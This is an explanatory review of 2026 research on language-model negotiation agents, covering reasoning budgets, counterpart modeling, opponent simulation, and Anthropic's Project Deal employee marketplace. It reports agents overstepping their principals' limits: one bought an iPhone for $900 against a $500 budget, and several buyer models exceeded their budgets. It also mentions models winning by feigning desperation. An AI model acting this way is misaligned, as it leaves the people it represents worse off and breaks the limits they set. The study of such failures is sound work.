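In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied reasoning only for the buyer in negotiations over 128 products from Amazon's catalog. The seller was always the same small, 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without extended reasoning. The buyer had a private budget, the seller had a private cost, and they had six rounds to agree. For a cologne with a list price of $70, the budget was $56 and the cost was $23.24, which left a surplus of $32.76.

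Each buyer negotiated four times over each product, or 512 times in all. GPT-5.4, released in early 2026, closed 91.8% of deals with high reasoning and 84.4% without. On the deals it closed, it took 43.8% of the surplus with reasoning and 42.9% without. The difference in share is about half its standard error and could easily be due to chance, but the difference in deals closed is far too large to be.

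Liu, Chen and colleagues combine both results in a reward. For a completed deal, with budget B, cost C and price P, it is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

When a deal is possible, the reward is the buyer's share of the surplus, and it is 0 if talks end without a deal. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the negotiation ends at once with a reward of −1.

Multiplying the deal rate by the share gives 0.402 with reasoning (0.918 × 0.438) and 0.362 without (0.844 × 0.429). The model without reasoning also went over budget in 0.78% of negotiations, which lowers its average to 0.354. These figures match the published rewards.

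Reasoning therefore raised the reward by about 0.048. Of this, 0.032 came from closing more deals, 0.009 from the larger share and 0.008 from staying within budget. Two thirds of the gain thus came from extra deals, and less than a fifth from better prices. (The total gain is itself uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.03.)

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested four other models in both modes. In each cell below, the figure without reasoning comes first.

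| Buyer | Deals closed (%) | Share on closed deals (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4 → 91.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 0.354 → 0.402 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.9 → 91.8 | 32.9 → 32.7 | 0.261 → 0.324 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.1 → 77.5 | 40.3 → 34.9 | 0.286 → 0.234 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 58.4 → 67.0 | 12.7 → 17.2 | −0.063 → 0.117 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 52.9 → 66.8 | 5.0 → 9.5 | −0.218 → −0.007 |

DeepSeek's model followed the same pattern, closing more deals with reasoning on but at the same price. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took a smaller share with reasoning on. The two smallest models got better prices with reasoning, but their prices without it were very poor. Much of the Qwen3 model's improvement came from going over budget less often, in 6% of negotiations with reasoning compared with 25% without it.

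The comparison may understate the effect of reasoning, because the prompt required every buyer to write a private thought before each message. The models labeled as non-reasoning therefore still reasoned a little.

None of these buyers took even half of the surplus, although GPT-5.4 faced a much weaker seller. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning paid more than the Nash price, so it was not exploiting the small seller. Better prices were available, since a 30-billion-parameter buyer that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained for this task took 84% of the surplus.

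When GPT-5.4 with high reasoning played the seller instead, the same model as buyer got only about 20% of the surplus on closed deals with reasoning on and 19% with it off. The published shares for this test appear to count failed talks as zero, so these figures are the published shares divided by the deal rate. The public list price may have helped the seller, because it was a natural starting point and could be well above the buyer's budget.

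### Knowing more about the counterpart

A longer chain of thought might improve the price a model negotiates by helping it work out its counterpart's limits and priorities. If so, giving the model that information directly should also help.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built TERMS-Bench, a test in which they could control what the model knew. The model bargains over a price for up to ten rounds with a program that has a hidden reservation value, a hidden level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. GPT-5.2 puts the program's moves into words but does not affect its prices.

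If the program is selling, it starts high and moves part of the way towards its reservation value each round:

new price = last price − λ × (last price − reservation value) + noise

With a last price of 80, a reservation value of 50 and λ = 0.2, the next price is about 74. An urgent or conciliatory counterpart has a higher λ and concedes faster. When the model makes large concessions, λ falls, especially if the counterpart is aggressive, so a generous model gets smaller concessions in return.

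The counterparts come in six families. Candid and Taciturn ones act mainly on their hidden traits, while Expressive and Strategic ones react more to the model's recent offers. Of these four, only Candid and Expressive counterparts reveal their stance in their wording. Stochastic counterparts have noisy prices and weak verbal cues, and Adversarial ones bargain aggressively.

Zhang and colleagues ran 13 models through 1,800 negotiations each, a third of which had no price that both sides could accept. They set reasoning effort to its highest level wherever a model allowed it, so the main results compare models with one another but do not show what reasoning adds. Every model except GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024, closed at least 95% of the possible deals. These models' average surplus shares, counting failed talks as zero, ranged from 52% for ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, which closed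 the most deals (99.9%), to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o mini got 19%, half as much as a simple program that moved 30% of the way to its reservation value with every offer.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini progressively more information about their counterpart. The table shows each model's share of the surplus when it saw only prices and decisions, without messages.

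| Information in the prompt | GPT-5 (%) | GPT-4o mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the counterpart | 55.8 | 20.1 |
| The formulas that govern its behavior | 61.0 | 16.5 |
| Also its family | 60.8 | 14.1 |
| Also its urgency and stance | 63.6 | 14.5 |
| Also its reservation value | 96.7 | 18.2 |

Giving GPT-5 all the information except the counterpart's reservation value (the worst price it would accept) raised GPT-5's share by only 8 points, about a fifth of the gain from full information. GPT-4o mini did not benefit from any level of information. Its share was 18% even when it was given the reservation value and could have offered just inside it. GPT-5 reasons before answering and GPT-4o mini doesn't, but GPT-5 is also much newer and more capable, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

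GPT-5 may have gained little because it didn't know the counterpart's reservation value, which determines how far the counterpart can go. Urgency and stance affect how fast the counterpart concedes, but knowing them may not help much without the reservation value. Zhang and colleagues partly address this with another experiment, in which they gave models the best possible estimate of all the hidden traits after each round, calculated with Bayes' rule. For Claude Opus 4.7, these estimates closed only 1% of the gap to a reference strategy computed for the simulator, while revealing the true traits closed the whole gap. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimates closed 18% of the gap.

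A model that uses extra reasoning to refine its beliefs about the counterpart may therefore not get a much better price. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of the 13 models but won only a middling 60% share.

### Concessions that buy nothing

Knowing the other side's priorities should be more useful when the two sides are negotiating several terms. A car dealer who learns that a customer badly wants a luxury interior can refuse to include it until the customer accepts a higher price. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning models do this.

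Two copies of Qwen3-235B, with reasoning on, negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery date, model, interior and warranty. Each side had its own randomly drawn priorities. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked summary of what the other wanted. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition and repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. The results below are for Qwen3, on a scale where 0 is the worst contract a party could sign and 1 is its ideal.

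| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew what the buyer wanted, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is well beyond chance. The seller's loss is less certain, at a little under twice its standard error, but the information at least didn't help the seller.

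The models had noticed the information. Another language model extracted each negotiator's beliefs about the other side from the reasoning traces. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of an informed buyer's stated beliefs correctly named one of the seller's five main priorities and which way the seller wanted it to go. That is not very impressive in itself, since the buyer could copy the priorities from a list in its prompt. But uninformed models also did better than chance, so they were inferring something from the conversation.

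Cosentino and colleagues then measured whether a model's changes to its offer gave the counterpart something the model believed the counterpart wanted, and whether the same changes improved the terms that mattered most to the model. A seller using its knowledge as leverage would do both, for example by offering faster delivery at a higher price. But the model's own gain when it changed its offer was usually near zero or negative. When only one side had information, the informed side tended to get the least back for its concessions.

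When the two sides wanted different options, such as different interiors or warranties, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers didn't recover the loss through the price. The final price differed by less than $1,000 on average between deals where the buyer gave way on the model or the interior and deals where the seller did. It followed the first price anyone mentioned and had little to do with how much either side cared about price.

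Reasoning was always on in this study, so the results don't show whether the models would have done worse without it. They do show that a model can write down the right facts about its counterpart and then make an offer that ignores the bargaining value of those facts. In the car deals, sellers seem to have treated the buyer's priorities as a list of requests to satisfy.

The TERMS-Bench results support the same conclusion. All 13 models took a smaller share, by 1 to 6 percentage points, from counterparts whose wording revealed their stance than from those whose wording was uninformative. Zhang and colleagues conclude that friendly language led models to concede too much and that pressure made them play badly. Removing all messages raised Claude Opus 4.6's and Grok 4.20's shares on completed deals by 4 percentage points each.

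### Simulating the counterpart's replies

Cosentino and colleagues made models plan their trades explicitly by requiring both sides to name, before every offer, one thing to give up, one thing to ask for in return and a concrete package. Among informed negotiators, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the agreements were no more efficient. The individual proposals looked sensible, but each side tended to answer a package with an unrelated package of its own.

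Better instructions can help without more reasoning. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic optimizer to rewrite GPT-5's negotiating advice while keeping its reasoning effort low. On 1,800 test negotiations, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.674 to 0.776. The score was its share of the surplus when a deal was possible and 1 for avoiding a deal when none was, minus a penalty for serious rule violations. The new advice included opening aggressively and conceding in small, shrinking steps. GPT-5 closed fewer deals with it but did better on those it closed.

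Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, instead changed what the model does with its extra computation. Their method is based on fictitious play, a procedure from game theory in which a player assumes that an opponent will behave as it has on average so far, and chooses the best reply to that. It is meant for repeated negotiations with the same counterpart. On each of its turns, the model works as follows:

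1. It reviews the earlier negotiations and summarizes what happened.
2. It brainstorms five different strategies and writes an actual offer and message for each.
3. A second language model studies the counterpart's past behavior and plays its part. If it is unsure how the counterpart would respond, it assumes the response that is best for the negotiating model.
4. The two models play out the rest of the negotiation from each of the five candidate messages until there is a deal or the talks fail.
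5. The negotiating model sends the candidate that earned the most in simulation.

The procedure repeats each turn, and each finished negotiation is added to the record that the second model analyzes. There is no further training.

How well this works depends on how accurate the imitation is. At each of the counterpart's turns, the simulation's error is the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any set of replies. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that, with rewards from 0 to 1, the best strategy against the simulation loses at most the sum of these errors against the real counterpart. With five turns and an error of 0.02 at each, the loss is at most 0.1. The guarantee applies to the best possible strategy against the simulation, which choosing among five candidates will not always find.

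They tested the method in two games against Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a buyer with a budget of 63 and a seller with a cost of 43 bargained over a price. In the other, each side held 25 units of a resource it valued little and 5 units of one the other side valued little, so both could gain by swapping. The table shows the change in reward, in the study's own points, compared with the same model answering directly. In the version shown in the middle column, the model had to imagine all five continuations within a single chain of thought.

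| Model and position | Ordinary thinking | Simulation in one chain of thought | Separate simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +2.0 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | −1.5 | +1.4 | +2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, swap, moving first | +27.5 | +16.8 | +30.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, swap, moving second | −0.7 | −11.2 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3, buyer | −0.4 | +2.6 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | +11.2 | +11.1 | +18.5 |
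| Qwen3, swap, moving first | −7.2 | −4.5 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3, swap, moving second | +16.9 | +9.2 | +29.7 |

Ordinary thinking lowered the reward in four of the eight cases, but only slightly compared with the variation between runs. Separate simulation earned a higher reward than ordinary thinking in all eight. Its advantage was much larger for Qwen3 than for Claude, where it was small enough to be noise, since each figure averages only ten runs.

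The method also uses far more computation than ordinary thinking because it plays out five negotiations every turn, and this alone could explain some of its advantage. Two variants help separate the causes. When Qwen3 simulated five candidates without first brainstorming different strategies, its gain as a buyer fell from 10.0 to 1.6, so simulation helps little if the candidates are too alike. When it brainstormed but then picked a candidate by judgment instead of simulation, it gained 4.1 as a buyer and 18.1 as a seller, so almost all of its benefit as a seller came from considering a wider range of strategies.

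Reasoning seems to help when it compares several offers by predicting how the counterpart would respond to each. A model can reason at length without doing this. In the car experiment, a seller could correctly infer that the buyer wanted a luxury interior and offer it, without considering what would happen if it asked for $2,000 more in exchange. A simulation of both offers would favor the higher price if the simulated buyer accepted it. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that models may not do this because they learned to reason mainly on mathematics and code, where there is no counterpart to respond.

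Their games involved a single price or two resources, and the model met the same counterpart repeatedly. In a one-off negotiation over ten terms, the second model would have no past behavior to study, and five candidates would cover a much smaller share of the possible trades.

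## Do stronger models exploit weaker ones?

More capable models usually get better terms than less capable ones, both in simulated negotiations and in a small market for real goods. Most studies of this gap report only prices or payoffs, which show that the weaker side did worse but not whether it got less than a fair share. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* compares outcomes with a fair baseline and tests the effect of reasoning budget separately from that of general capability.

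### Why joint gains and the stronger side's take rise together

The study covers more than 5,000 games and over 30 models. Its main measure of capability is LMArena Elo, which comes from people's votes. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated *d* points above another should win a vote with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore corresponds to winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 400 points to 91%. Voters judge answers to ordinary requests, so a high rating can reflect knowledge or a pleasant writing style as much as skill at reasoning.

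As the rating rose, the models created more value together, and stronger models also took more from weaker ones. Play turned from fair to exploitative at a rating within the range of models available in 2026.

Finding a good trade makes it easier to claim a large share, which helps explain why the stronger side takes more even as deals become better for the two sides together. In the earlier example, issue X is worth 70 points to A and 30 to B, and issue Y is worth 30 to A and 70 to B.

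| Agreement | A's points | B's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve both issues | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A takes 76% of both issues | 76 | 24 | 100 |
| A takes X and 20% of Y | 76 | 56 | 132 |
| A takes X, B takes Y (Nash solution) | 70 | 70 | 140 |

If A notices that the two sides value the issues differently, it can propose a deal that gives itself 76 points and B 56. Otherwise, A can get 76 points only by demanding 76% of everything, and B may well refuse the remaining 24. B is much more likely to accept 56 points, and if it expected to halve both issues, it will get more than it expected.

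In this third deal, A exploits B by the Nash benchmark, since B gets 14 points less than the fair 70. But B still gets 6 points more than it would by halving everything with a counterpart as limited as itself. More generally, if A takes X and a fraction *t* of Y, B gets 70 − 70*t*. B does worse than the fair baseline whenever *t* is above zero, but worse than halving only when *t* is above 2/7, or about 29%.

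The weaker side can thus end up better or worse off with a stronger counterpart than with a weak one, depending on how much of the extra value the stronger one keeps. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* concludes that choosing a more capable model does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

The point at which a model turns from fair to exploitative play also depends on its counterpart's ability, so it isn't a fixed level of capability. Two equally able models in a symmetrical game should each get about the fair amount on average if they find efficient deals, and less if they don't. A model that overtakes its counterpart in ability should eventually get more than the fair amount.

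### Items, treaties and shared budgets

The size of the stronger model's advantage depended on whether the players were dividing items, bargaining over a treaty or budgeting for shared projects.

As the gap in capability widened, outcomes changed less in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. One guess is that treaty terms often allow a compromise, whereas an item goes entirely to one side, so a single bad concession does more damage. The evidence about treaties is mixed, though. The thesis version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, from April 2026, reports the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and in diplomatic accords. Both findings could be true if the stronger side took more than its fair share in many treaty games but the excess grew only slowly as the gap widened.

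When money was scarce in the budgeting game, the players mainly struggled to coordinate. A project gets funded only if enough players put money into it, and a model can't take an unfair share of an unfunded project.

The budgeting game also uses a different benchmark from the other two games. Suppose a project costs 60 and is worth 80 to A and 40 to B. Under Lindahl cost sharing, A gets two thirds of the benefit, so it pays two thirds of the cost. A pays 40 and gains 40, while B pays 20 and gains 20. Under the Nash solution, A would pay 50 and B would pay 10, so each would gain 30. A payment of 40 by A is therefore exactly fair by the Lindahl rule but 10 too low by the Nash rule. As a result, a given exploitation score doesn't mean quite the same thing in the budgeting game as in the other two.

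Some games had up to ten players. Preliminary results in the thesis suggest that capable models can keep their advantage in larger groups, and sometimes increase it, through coalitions and focal points. A focal point is an option that each player expects the others to choose because it stands out. For example, a model that writes the first sensible proposal in a group of ten might get favorable terms simply because the others need something to agree on.

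### More capability helped, but more thinking often did not

The study varied Elo and the reasoning budget in the same set of games. Models with higher Elo dependably took more from weaker ones, but a larger reasoning budget did not reliably improve a model's results.

This fits the Amazon product negotiations, where GPT-5.4's share of the surplus as a buyer rose by less than one percentage point with high reasoning. The car negotiations and the tests of simulated replies suggest that this happens because models can think at length without comparing how the counterpart would respond to different offers.

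Reasoning could still play a role despite this finding. Many of the most highly rated models of 2026 had reasoning training, which may have changed how they bargain at any budget. The effect could also look unreliable because it averages clear gains for some models with losses for others.

### A market for real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco let its Claude models buy and sell their belongings in December 2025. Each person had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them individually for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Claude agents acting for them then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without checking back with anyone.

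Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable public model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its participants exchanged the goods afterward. More than 500 items were listed in that market, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

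Opus and Haiku both come from Anthropic, so differences between developers cannot explain the results. But the comparison is of general capability rather than reasoning, because Opus is better than Haiku at most things and Anthropic did not vary how much either model reasoned.

Since the same people offered the same goods in every market, Anthropic could compare an item's prices when different agents traded it. Among the 161 items that sold at least twice, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller (p = 0.030), and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer (p = 0.015). These differences are about 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05. In a narrower comparison of 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more.

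The next table combines the two estimates to give the expected price for each pairing, relative to a sale between two Haiku agents. This assumes the effects are additive.

| | Haiku buyer | Opus buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku seller | $0 | −$2.45 |
| Opus seller | +$2.68 | +$0.23 |

When both sides use Opus, the price is almost the same as when both use Haiku. Opus's price advantage therefore comes at the other side's expense and disappears once everyone upgrades. Each participant still has a reason to upgrade, because those who stay with Haiku while others move to Opus lose money. People in the real market averaged about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases each. Over that many trades, a person with the weaker model would lose about $14.

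Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 effect of the buyer's model estimated by comparing like with like. Part of the gap probably arises because Haiku and Opus buyers bought different things, so $2.45 is the better estimate of a weaker buyer's loss.

### Better terms or better opportunities?

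People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku (p = 0.001), a large difference given that each person took part in 5.4 deals on average, counting both purchases and sales. The evidence that Opus was better at selling a given item is weaker. Items were 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell with Opus, but the p-value of 0.057 was just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

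Better agents might create additional deals, or they might reach a buyer or an item before weaker agents do. The totals suggest that at least some of the effect comes from reaching deals first. The real market, where every agent was Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three versions averaged about 199. If Opus mainly created deals that would not otherwise have happened, the all-Opus market should have had more deals. But the evidence is weak because this is only one market, and one of the other three was also all-Opus.

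The same question affects the price estimates, because only completed deals have a price. An Opus seller might get more for a lamp by bargaining harder with the same buyer or by finding a more eager one. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates may overstate the effect of negotiation if Opus found better opportunities. The seller gets the money either way, but finding a more eager buyer is not exploitation, and may even create value by getting the lamp to the person who wants it most.

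Two items sold for more when Opus was the seller's agent than when Haiku was. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several interested agents and sold it for $65, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. A broken folding bicycle went to the same person for $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku. In the $65 bicycle sale, the seller's agent asked $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on the midpoint. When agents split the difference like this, each extra dollar on the asking price adds 50 cents to the final price, as long as the buyer doesn't respond with a lower offer. A seller can therefore gain a good deal just by asking for more.

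Whether $38 was an exploitative price depends on the buyer's and seller's reservation values, which outsiders can't observe. In the all-Opus market, the buyer's agent announced that it had up to $100 for a bicycle, but every participant received a $100 budget, and a broken bicycle may have been worth much less to the buyer. If it was worth $100, the Nash price was at least $50, even if the seller was willing to give it away, so a seller who got $38 received less than a fair share. If the buyer's limit was $60 and the seller's was $16, the Nash price was exactly $38, and the buyer who paid $65 overpaid.

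The averages have the same limitation. If the surplus on an item was $20, an extra $2.68 would shift an equal split by 13 percentage points, to 63 to 37. If the surplus was $50, the shift would be only 5 points. Anthropic reports neither surplus shares nor a fair price, so the experiment shows that the better model got better prices, but not that those prices were unfair.

### What the participants noticed

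The participants did not seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06.

These averages are weak evidence that the deals were fair. Opus had an advantage both as a buyer and as a seller. If the scale ran from 1 for unfair to the buyer to 7 for unfair to the seller, the ratings of its favorable sales and favorable purchases would cancel out in the average. They would not cancel out if the scale ran from unfair to oneself to unfair to the other person. On either scale, a rating of 4 reflects only how fair people thought a deal was, and a person who doesn't know the other side's limit can easily think a lopsided deal is fair.

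Anthropic also asked people to rank their results from all four markets without telling them which model had represented them. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

That is too small a group to establish that people cannot tell the difference. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true proportion were the 61% observed, a study would need roughly 170 people to detect the preference reliably. Satisfaction ratings also favored Opus, by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but that difference could easily be chance.

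Still, these participants could compare four sets of results for the same belongings, whereas an ordinary user who sends one agent to a market sees only one price and can't tell what a better agent would have got. Anthropic raises the possibility that inequality between users could grow this way without the losing side realizing it. The participants may also have had little reason to care, because the sums were small.

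### Losses from not knowing what a person wants

A person might get a poor deal for reasons other than having a weaker agent. In the San Francisco market, one participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had predicted his taste correctly but had no information about what he owned.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) examined this problem in a more controlled market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Claude agents then pitched and traded the books on an open trading floor. Participants also ranked ten books themselves so Anthropic could check how well each agent understood the person it represented.

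Ten books form 45 pairs. The agent ranked 61% of these pairs, or about 27, in the same order as the person did. Guessing would get half of them right. Anthropic notes that this is a good result for such a short conversation. But if the pairs are typical of the choices that come up in trading, an agent that accepts every swap it believes to be an improvement would leave the person with a book they like less about 39% of the time.

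According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short of the best possible result mainly because the agents lacked information about the participants. Such losses aren't exploitation, since two agents can each make an honest mistake that leaves both of their principals worse off and benefits nobody.

Capability mattered here too. Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, so chance is a much smaller problem than it was with four markets. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. As in the first experiment, this comparison between models does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

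### Thin margins and broken budgets

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, simulated shopping with agents on both sides and found that buyers lost less than sellers from using a weaker model. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than when both agents were equally capable. Sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit.

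The second figure sounds much worse, but a small change in price can have a large effect on profit. Suppose a shop pays $86 for an item and normally sells it for $100, which gives a profit of $14. If a weak agent sells it for $98, the price has fallen by 2% and the profit by $2, or 14%. The two published figures could therefore reflect price differences of similar size. (The 14% is also a maximum, whereas the 2% describes what tended to happen.)

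A loss of 2% is well below the 12% that separated Haiku and Opus buyers in Anthropic's market. The models were different, but the goods may also explain part of the difference between the two results. Retail products have familiar prices, and neither side is likely to stray far from them. A used snowboard or a cardboard jack-o'-lantern has no familiar price, so a good bargainer has more room to move it.

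Zhu, Sun and colleagues, like Anthropic, compare prices and profits under different agents. They at least state a reference point for fairness, which is a negotiation between equally capable models. This comparison shows how much a principal loses by having the weaker agent. It would show whether that loss was unfair only if equally matched agents reliably reached a fair price. The earlier tests give reason to doubt this, because the models buying Amazon products mostly paid well above the Nash price.

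Cases where an agent ignores its instructions are more costly than a 2% difference. In one, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900. If $500 was the most the buyer would pay, the purchase left them $400 worse off than no deal.

A seller who knows that some agents will exceed their budgets could exploit them deliberately. But an agent can overspend against any counterpart, even one that is not trying to exploit it, so overspending is better described as a failure to serve the principal. Reasoning seems to reduce this failure, as it did for the small Qwen3 buyer of Amazon products. *The Illusion of Rationality* notes that Zhu, Sun and colleagues also saw the opposite failure, in which agents reached no deal even though both sides could have accepted some price.

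### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini

The widest gap between a stronger and a weaker model comes from *The Illusion of Rationality*, by Ríos, Manrique and colleagues. They paired six models available in late 2025: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The games come from *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), which introduced the NegotiationArena framework and found that GPT-4 was the best negotiator overall at the time.

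In a multi-round ultimatum game, Gemini 2.5 Pro as proposer kept an average of 83.35 against GPT-4.1 mini, apparently out of a pot of 100. That is about 33 points more than it would get under the Nash solution, which is an equal split. By that benchmark, this is the clearest case of exploitation among these pairings.

However, the proposer has a natural advantage in this game, since a responder that cares only about money should accept 17 as a last offer. Gemini did noticeably better as proposer than the other models did, which suggests a difference in ability. GPT-4.1 mini also could have pressed for more in earlier rounds.

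In a trading game, each player starts with a stock of two resources and has to "maximize" its total. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues score a player by the net change in the number of units it holds:

R = Σ (final quantity − initial quantity), added up over the types of resource

With this score, every unit that one player gains is a unit that the other loses, so the two scores always add up to zero. Both players score zero if they exchange ten units for ten or make no deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently came out ahead when it moved first. Whenever it came out ahead, its counterpart had given away more units than it received and would have scored better by refusing to trade.

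That may not be exploitation, though it looks like a severe form of it, because the instructions were deliberately vague. Models were free to pursue a balanced stock or a large amount of one resource, so a model that gives up 12 plentiful units for 8 scarce ones may have met its goal and still score −4.

The results for buying and selling are less one-sided. The seller's cost was 40 and the buyer's limit was 60, so the fair price by the Nash standard was 50. Each model played 120 games in each role, 20 against each of the six models, including itself. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a poor buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles.

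### How much of Gemini's advantage is reasoning?

*The Illusion of Rationality* examines whether better "reasoning capabilities" lead to more rational bargaining, but it uses the phrase to mean performance on general benchmarks. It does not switch reasoning on and off or vary any model's reasoning budget.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that dominated, always reasons before it answers. The three OpenAI models in the study don't, including GPT-4.1 mini, which did worst. This is consistent with the idea that reasoning models exploit models that answer immediately. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also came from a different company than GPT-4.1 mini and was much larger and more expensive, and any of these differences could explain the result.

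The comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini offers some evidence that models can differ widely in bargaining ability even when neither is a reasoning model. Both came out in the same release, and Ríos, Manrique and colleagues describe the models' general benchmark scores as very close, yet GPT-4.1 bargained substantially better. Those benchmarks evidently don't measure whatever accounts for the difference.

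In the study, each model also bargained with a copy of itself over surpluses ranging from 10 to 90. The seller got more of the surplus when it was small, and the buyer got more when it was large. Claude's buyer and seller split the surplus evenly when it was about 50, which put the price about 25 above cost. Gemini's did so when it was about 65, with the price about 32 above cost.

The seller names the first price without knowing the buyer's limit. These figures suggest that it aims for roughly the same markup whatever that limit is, so it would take most of a small surplus but only a minor part of a large one. Gemini's higher markup makes it the tougher seller, but this doesn't require it to understand its counterpart better.

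Ríos, Manrique and colleagues interpret the differences between models as separate strategic equilibria. Their experiment does not establish this, because they did not test whether any model could do better by changing its strategy. Different average payoffs show only that the models have different bargaining habits, and some of those habits earn less than the models could have obtained.

### The pull of the first price

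If the final price closely follows the opening price, a model can take more from a weaker counterpart simply by opening higher. *The Illusion of Rationality* tested for this in 100 games in which each model played against itself. The seller's cost varied from 20 to 40 and the buyer's limit from 60 to 80. To compare games with different limits, the researchers converted each price into a position between the two:

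position = (price − seller's cost) / (buyer's limit − seller's cost)

A price's position runs from 0, where the buyer gets the whole surplus, to 1, where the seller does. The positions of the first and final prices were strongly correlated, at about 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the games by either position gave the same order. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues see the strong correlation as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number mentioned.

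Some of the correlation comes from the conversion. Suppose a seller always opens at 55 and sells at 50. With a cost of 20 and a limit of 60, the opening position is 0.875 and the final position is 0.75. With a cost of 40 and a limit of 80, they are 0.375 and 0.25. The two positions rise and fall together even though neither price changes. A cleaner test would assign the opening price at random and measure how far the final price moved in response.

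This is a practical concern because the models' opening prices clustered around 50 and other multiples of five, whatever the seller's cost. Such habits are themselves a weakness, since a buyer who knows that a seller tends to open at 50 regardless of its cost learns little from that price about what the seller would accept.

Other evidence also suggests that first prices matter. In the car negotiations that Cosentino and colleagues ran, the final price also followed the first one mentioned, and the Opus agent that got $65 for the ruby had started $20 higher than the Haiku agent. In both cases, the seller's reasons for its opening price may also have affected the final price, so neither case isolates the effect of the opening price.

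### Where a stronger model gains little

More capable models do not reliably get a larger share of the surplus. In negotiations over Amazon products, GPT-5.4 took less than half of it when buying from a much weaker model, while a small buyer model trained for the task took most of it.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the division of value depended more on which company made a model than on how capable the model was. This partly conflicts with *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, where more capable models took more from weaker ones. Differences between companies could explain part of the *Scaling Laws* result if the companies with the highest-rated models also trained them to bargain harder. Anthropic's comparison of Opus with Haiku, which both come from the same company, still found an advantage for the stronger model, though without a fair benchmark.

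A model's behavior can also change the outcome, even when its capability stays the same. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* found in 2024 that a model could substantially raise its win rate by acting aggressively or pretending to be desperate. A weaker model could in principle use the same tactics against a stronger one.

A larger test of pairings may help settle which models come out ahead. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (December 5, 2026) reported that Yale researchers had run 15,000 negotiations between five leading models, but it did not name the models or the winner.

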